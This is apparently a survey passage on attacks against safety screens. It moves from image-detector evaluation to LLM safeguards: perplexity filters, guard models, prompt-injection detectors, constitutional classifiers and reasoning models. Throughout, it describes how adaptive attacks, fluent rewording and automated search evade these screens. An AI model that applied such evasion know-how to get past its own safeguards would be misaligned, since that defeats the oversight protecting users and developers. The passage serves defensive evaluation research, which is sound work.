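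An attacker can evade the test more easily by including fewer adversarial images in each batch. When 10 of 50 images were made with ordinary PGD and the rest were clean, USAD detected 35% of the batches, while the feature-spread test alone detected 78%. A single adversarial image among thousands of clean ones would barely change either statistic.

Three of these five evaluations include an attack on the detector itself, which was rare in 2017. Five papers are too few to establish a trend, and none of the three attacks gives strong reason to trust the robustness it measured.

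### Attackers who do not know the detector

Designers who don't test against an informed attack can object that real attackers rarely have a detector's parameters. In *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) draw on industrial experience to argue more broadly that people who evade machine-learning systems mostly use simple tactics, and that security practitioners have therefore given adversarial defences low priority. They want researchers to state precisely what an attacker can do and what the attack would cost.

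Keeping a defence secret makes attacks harder, because images made on a copy of it usually need larger changes to fool the original. For a service that mainly faces cropped, blurred or overlaid pictures, a detector that stops those may be more useful than one that resists PGD.

But this argument gives little support to the usual evaluation. Designers who leave out the informed attacker normally test on PGD or Carlini-Wagner images, which require the gradients of the classifier or a similar model. They assume an attacker who is skilled enough to compute gradients but never considers that a detector might be present. If real attackers use simple tactics, designers should test those tactics instead.

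Attackers also do not need the real parameters. Carlini and Wagner evaded MagNet using copies they had trained themselves. Many commercial vision-language models are available only as a service, so researchers use the same approach and attack them with images made on other models. The SAEgis paper cites a 2026 study by Zhao and colleagues that reports success rates near 100% against GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Those attacks did not have to evade a detector, but they show that hiding the parameters gave the models little protection.

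How much secrecy helps depends on what remains secret. FeatureLens uses published formulas and a small classifier, so an attacker could train a close copy. A detector like GraphRectify keeps its central part when the classifier changes, so anyone who obtained the old detector would have most of the new one. Random choices that change with each image are harder to copy, as the dropout detector showed, although attackers could still average over them.

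Apruzzese and colleagues' argument is about how often sophisticated attacks happen, while testing with an informed attack shows what happens when one does. A defender needs to know both the frequency and the outcome to estimate risk. A designer who expects only uninformed attackers can still claim robustness against them, provided the evaluation includes images made on a copy of the detector.

### Letting AI systems write the attack

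Adaptive evaluations are rare partly because each detector needs its own attack and few people have experience writing them. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measures how often AI agents can break published image defences without human help. One agent broke 75% of defences written as short exercises, but 13% of defences in researchers' original code. With a stronger language model, the rates were 54% and 21%. These agents used models available by early 2025, so the rates probably understate what current systems can do.

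Even an agent with a success rate of 21% can make a detector easier to evaluate. A designer could have the agent attack a new detector before publication and quickly check whether it succeeded, since anyone can verify a break by running the images through the classifier and the detector. This would most help designers who have no specialist to ask.

An agent's failure to break a detector is as hard to interpret as a person's. At these rates, the agent would fail to break most defences in their original code whether or not they were robust. The binarization test could help because it runs automatically and gives the agent a score to improve before it attacks the real detector. But the agent could learn to find the planted images in ways that do not work on the real detector, so a high score would not prove that the attack was strong enough.

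## Language models that screen prompts before answering

Attackers misuse language models mainly through jailbreaks and prompt injections. In a jailbreak, a user words a request so that the model gives help its developer trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, someone plants instructions in a web page, email or file that the model reads while working for somebody else. Developers screen for both with filters that flag improbable text, separate classifiers that label prompts or answers as harmful, and models that reason about a request before they reply. As with images, the attacker needs one input that both produces the wrong behaviour and passes the screen.

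### Filters for improbable text

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to each possible next token. Perplexity measures how improbable a whole text is to the model. For a prompt X of n tokens,

$$\log \text{PPL}(X) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{i-1})$$

If every token in a prompt has a probability of 1/20, the prompt's perplexity is 20. Early automated jailbreaks contained strings of gibberish, which have a very high perplexity, but a short string can go undetected in a long ordinary prompt. For example, forty tokens with a probability of 1/20 and ten with a probability of 1/10,000 have a combined perplexity of only 69. A windowed filter scores short stretches separately, and a window covering just those ten tokens has a perplexity of 10,000.

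Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested a simple and a windowed perplexity filter on an attack that succeeded 79% of the time against one model and 96% against another. They set the threshold at the highest perplexity of any plain harmful request in their test set, so the filter let every plain request through and flagged only more unusual text. At most 1% of attack prompts passed the simple filter, and none passed the windowed one.

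Jain and colleagues then added perplexity to the attack's objective in a weighted sum, much as Metzen and colleagues had done with an image detector's loss. The attack could not satisfy both terms. At the largest perplexity weight that left the attack effective, only 20% of the prompts passed the windowed filter. They called this "a stark departure from the vision literature", where they would have expected an optimiser to succeed quickly.

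But when an attack that optimizes a weighted sum of objectives fails, that is weak evidence that the filter is robust, as the work on orthogonal gradient descent showed for images. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) later reported an adaptive attack that beat a windowed perplexity filter on a strongly safety-trained model. The filter's threshold accepted 99.9% of ordinary text, so it was looser than the one Jain and colleagues used.

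An attacker can also use fluent text instead of gibberish. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), a windowed filter blocked every prompt from an attack that produced odd text and none from one that produced fluent text. A Google report, *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), found the same difference for injected instructions.

False alarms also limit how strict the threshold can be. The windowed filter that Jain and colleagues tested flagged about 9% of ordinary instructions on average, and between 2% and 16% depending on the model. Code, web addresses and mathematics naturally have high perplexity. In *SelfGrader* (2026), a perplexity filter flagged no benign prompts from three test sets but 62% of those from a fourth. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) concludes that such a filter could support other defences but is not practical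 on its own.

### Searching text instead of pixels

An attacker can change a pixel value by 1/255 and follow the gradient to the next small change. Text offers no such step, because a token is either replaced or not, and one replacement can change the model's behaviour unpredictably. The attack that Jain and colleagues tested used 513,000 model evaluations, and they estimated that such attacks cost five to six orders of magnitude more than attacks on image classifiers. (A model that also accepts images gives the attacker pixels to optimise again, which is the problem that the SAEgis detector addresses.)

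Attackers have other methods when gradients are weak. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues call gradient attacks on text unreliable and recommend methods that work directly on the wording. They ran a competition with more than 500 participants. On a selected set of scenarios, automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants collectively succeeded on every scenario. With image classifiers, simple algorithms had been far better than any person at finding adversarial examples.

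Researchers also have no agreed definition of a small change to text. An image attacker must keep the picture looking the same, but nobody compares a jailbreak with an original prompt, so the attacker may rewrite the prompt completely. Tramèr's equivalence theorem therefore does not apply as it stands, and researchers cannot use it to check whether a claimed prompt detector is plausible. Jain and colleagues proposed limiting the attacker's computation instead of the size of the change. *Position* (2025) argues that robustness problems for language models are less clearly defined, harder to solve and harder to evaluate than older ones.

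*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) proves that for some language models, no filter can tell certain harmful prompts from innocent ones if it runs much faster than the model. The proof assumes the existence of time-lock puzzles, which are messages that nobody can open without a set amount of computing time. The model runs long enough to open a puzzle that the filter cannot. The theorem concerns specially constructed models and prompts, so it does not show that a filter for any particular commercial model must fail. It also does not rule out screens that use the model's internal values or examine its answer.

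### Classifiers that judge prompts and answers

A guard model is a language model trained to label text as safe or unsafe. It responds to meaning, so fluent wording does not automatically defeat it. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, one guard model blocked 96% of the fluent attack prompts and 98% of the same requests when sent without an attack.

Image detectors look for signs of tampering in pictures with innocent content, whereas a harm classifier has to recognise harmful content. This can favour the defender, because an altered image can pass the detector and still fool the image classifier, but a jailbreaker gains nothing from a prompt and answer that are completely harmless. However, people disagree about what counts as harmful, while whether an image was altered has a definite answer. Prompt injection also removes much of the advantage, because an instruction to delete a file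 may be normal in one context and damaging in another.

Nasr and colleagues attacked four detectors of prompt injection with an automated search guided by each detector's confidence score. The attack succeeded more than 90% of the time against Protect AI, PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor, and 71% of the time against PIGuard. Many of the successful prompts showed no obvious harmful intent, so a stricter threshold would have flagged benign prompts much more often. Nasr and colleagues point out the parallel with Carlini and Wagner's 2017 results on images, but still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attacks.

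The study tested twelve defences, including the four detectors. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve. The rates are not comparable between defences, because each test used the original paper's benchmark. The attackers also had large computing budgets.

Like detectors that used an image classifier's features, detectors that read a language model's internal values have been vulnerable to adaptive attacks. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) describes earlier work in which attackers optimised for a harmful answer and normal-looking internal values at the same time. These attacks evaded several such detectors, including one that used the Mahalanobis distance on thousands of dimensions.

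LADE, the detector in *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge* (2026), uses the probabilities that the protected model gives to the first token of its answer. After further training on examples of successful evasions, it recognised 96% of 50 harmful prompts. When the attack was optimised again for this new version, the detection rate fell to 48%, still twice the original detector's 24%.

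*SelfGrader* reports that an adaptive attack on its own detector never succeeded. The paper suggests this was partly because the attack optimised a particular decision token, while the deployed detector places the prompt inside a much longer set of instructions. If so, the attack did not target the system as deployed, and its failure is weak evidence that the detector is robust.

Screening the answer works best when the developer knows exactly what must not appear in it. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defences for embedded secrets with more than 20,000 attacks from a system that learned from its failures. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. When ordinary software checked each answer before delivery, no secrets leaked in 15,000 attacks. Harm classifiers have a harder task because no program can list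 every dangerous answer in advance.

### Constitutional classifiers

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published the most detailed measurements of a screen for dangerous answers. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) wrote a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, which they called a constitution, and had a language model use it to generate training examples for two classifiers. One checks the prompt, and the other checks the answer as the model writes it and can stop it at any token.

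They aimed to prevent universal jailbreaks, which are strategies that work on the vast majority of questions in a dangerous field, such as chemical or biological weapons. They invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a successful report. They estimated that 183 active participants spent about 4,720 hours on it. A jailbreak counted as universal if it got the model to answer all ten test questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model. None of the 113 reported jailbreaks did, although nine got answers to more than six questions.

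The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, too much for a usable product. An improved version added only 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate and required 23.7% more computation. On automated tests, it cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to under 5%. The thousands of hours of human testing were done on the prototype, so the evidence for the improved version came mainly from automated tests. Anthropic later reported that participants in a bug bounty had found one universal jailbreak for the first generation.

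In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that judging prompts and answers separately missed some attacks, because some answers look harmless without the prompt. Their exchange classifier evaluates the two together. To save computation, they then screened every exchange with a lightweight classifier and used a more compute-intensive one only for suspicious exchanges. In the final system, the first stage is a linear probe, a weighted sum of values that the protected model has already computed. It passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage.

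The table compares the systems. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that got a system to answer more than five of eight test questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model gives.

| System | Red-team attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Relative computing cost | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 100 | 0.073% |
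| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage classifier | 569,000 | 5 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The reduction in compute is large and easy to verify, but the gain in robustness is less certain because it rests on small counts of vulnerabilities. At the oldest system's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce about 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, but would produce one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The systems also protected different models, and the bounty rules changed between tests.

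Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final system in about 1,736 hours. Participants in the bounty on the two-stage system had not found one either, but experts working outside the bounty did, with substantial effort and automated tools. Failure to find a universal jailbreak in a bounty is therefore not good evidence that none exists.

A refusal rate of 0.05% also eases the base-rate problem. In the earlier example of 100 attacks among 1,000,000 harmless inputs, a false positive rate that low would make about 15% of the flags correct, instead of less than 1%.

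### Reasoning before answering

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it replies, and developers can let it spend more computation on these steps. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the extra computation makes attacks fail more often, using OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini without training them against the attacks.

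When the correct behaviour was unambiguous, such as solving a sum while ignoring text the attacker controlled, the attacks' success rate usually fell towards zero as the models reasoned for longer. More reasoning made little difference when an attacker kept rewording a request for harmful information. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to ambiguity, since a reworded request may no longer break the model's rules, and more reasoning does not settle what those rules should be.

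Forty people also attacked o1-preview at five levels of reasoning without knowing which level they faced. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level and 22.6 at the highest, with little change across the middle three. When the researchers reused successful prompts at other levels, the success rate was 36% at the lowest level and 19% at the highest. Needing twice as many attempts makes an attack harder, but only slightly for an attacker who can automate them.

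Attackers can also make a model's reasoning too short or unproductive. In most settings, attacks succeeded more often when a model reasoned for an unusually long time. In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) found that longer reasoning also helped smaller open models, but made them less robust when the attacker had access to the intermediate steps. According to *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025), extra reasoning improves robustness most in models that are already robust.

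*Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) shows how misleading it can be to test these models with fixed prompts. The table gives the success rate of jailbreaks before and after activation consistency training (ACT). The adaptive attacker used reinforcement learning to learn from its results.

| Model | Fixed prompts, before | Adaptive attacker, before | Adaptive attacker, after |
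|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 12.2% | 94% | 1% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 30.0% | 97% | 0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.6% | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 63.2% | 100% | 14% |

GPT-OSS-20B looked five times as robust as Qwen3-8B on fixed prompts, but the adaptive attacker defeated both almost every time. The low attack success rates after training need an independent test, because they come from the designers' own attacker and RADAR's similarly low rates on images probably reflected a poor search for attacks.

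Reasoning has not clearly improved dedicated detectors either. *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (2026) compared several language models as judges of prompts, and all had a better F1 score (which combines precision and the true positive rate) without reasoning. The reasoning budgets were small, so longer reasoning might give a different result. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) calls it an open question whether longer thinking helps a model resist manipulation or whether an attack steers the reasoning from the start.

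### What an attack costs

Nasr and colleagues report that nearly every defense they tested fails, while Cunningham and colleagues report one serious vulnerability in 198,000 attempts. These results are compatible because the two groups measured different things. Nasr and colleagues measured how often an attacker with a large budget eventually achieves a single harmful goal. Cunningham and colleagues divided the number of broad, detailed jailbreaks by the total number of attempts, most of which were steps in someone's search for a jailbreak.

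The broader criterion suits harms that require many correct answers. Sharma and colleagues give the example of an attacker who has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step of a process. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting detailed answers to all of them in a ten-step process is only 0.6%. But a universal jailbreak would break that independence, because the same method would work at every step.

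Evading a screen can also make the answers worse. When Cunningham and colleagues applied two evasion methods to Claude Opus 4 on difficult science questions, its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one method and 49% with the other. Attackers similarly had to distort images more to evade detectors, but here the loss of accuracy makes the result less useful to the attacker. The gap between the two methods suggests that a better method might reduce accuracy less.

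A provider that runs the model on its own servers can log suspicious prompts and close accounts. Xu and colleagues made this argument for image services, and it is stronger for text because searching for a prompt that works usually takes more queries. Jain and colleagues thought perplexity filters might help identify malicious users. Participants in Anthropic's first test received more feedback on their answers than a real attacker would, so the hours they spent may understate the effort an outsider needs. The payments may also have been too small to attract the most capable attackers. Once someone publishes a working jailbreak, other people can use it with almost no effort.

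Screening prompts does not protect a model whose weights are public, because its user can remove the screen or retrain the model. Keeping a defence secret adds only a little protection. Nasr and colleagues tested MELON, a defence against prompt injection that relies on a hidden prompt. Their attack succeeded 76% of the time without knowledge of the defence and 95% of the time with it.

Combining several screens hinders attackers most when the screens make different mistakes. If each of two screens misses 10% of attacks, the pair misses 1% if their mistakes are independent, but 10% if both miss the same attacks. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe's scores correlated less with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other. Combining the probe with a classifier worked best on recorded attacks. An adaptive attacker can search for prompts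 that every screen misses, as attackers did with images against combinations of detectors. Nasr and colleagues also got past combined guardrails.

The extra effort required of attackers matters more for harms that take many successful attempts. Someone seeking reliable instructions for a long and dangerous process may give up or lose their account before collecting enough correct answers, while someone who wants an assistant to forward one confidential email needs to succeed only once.
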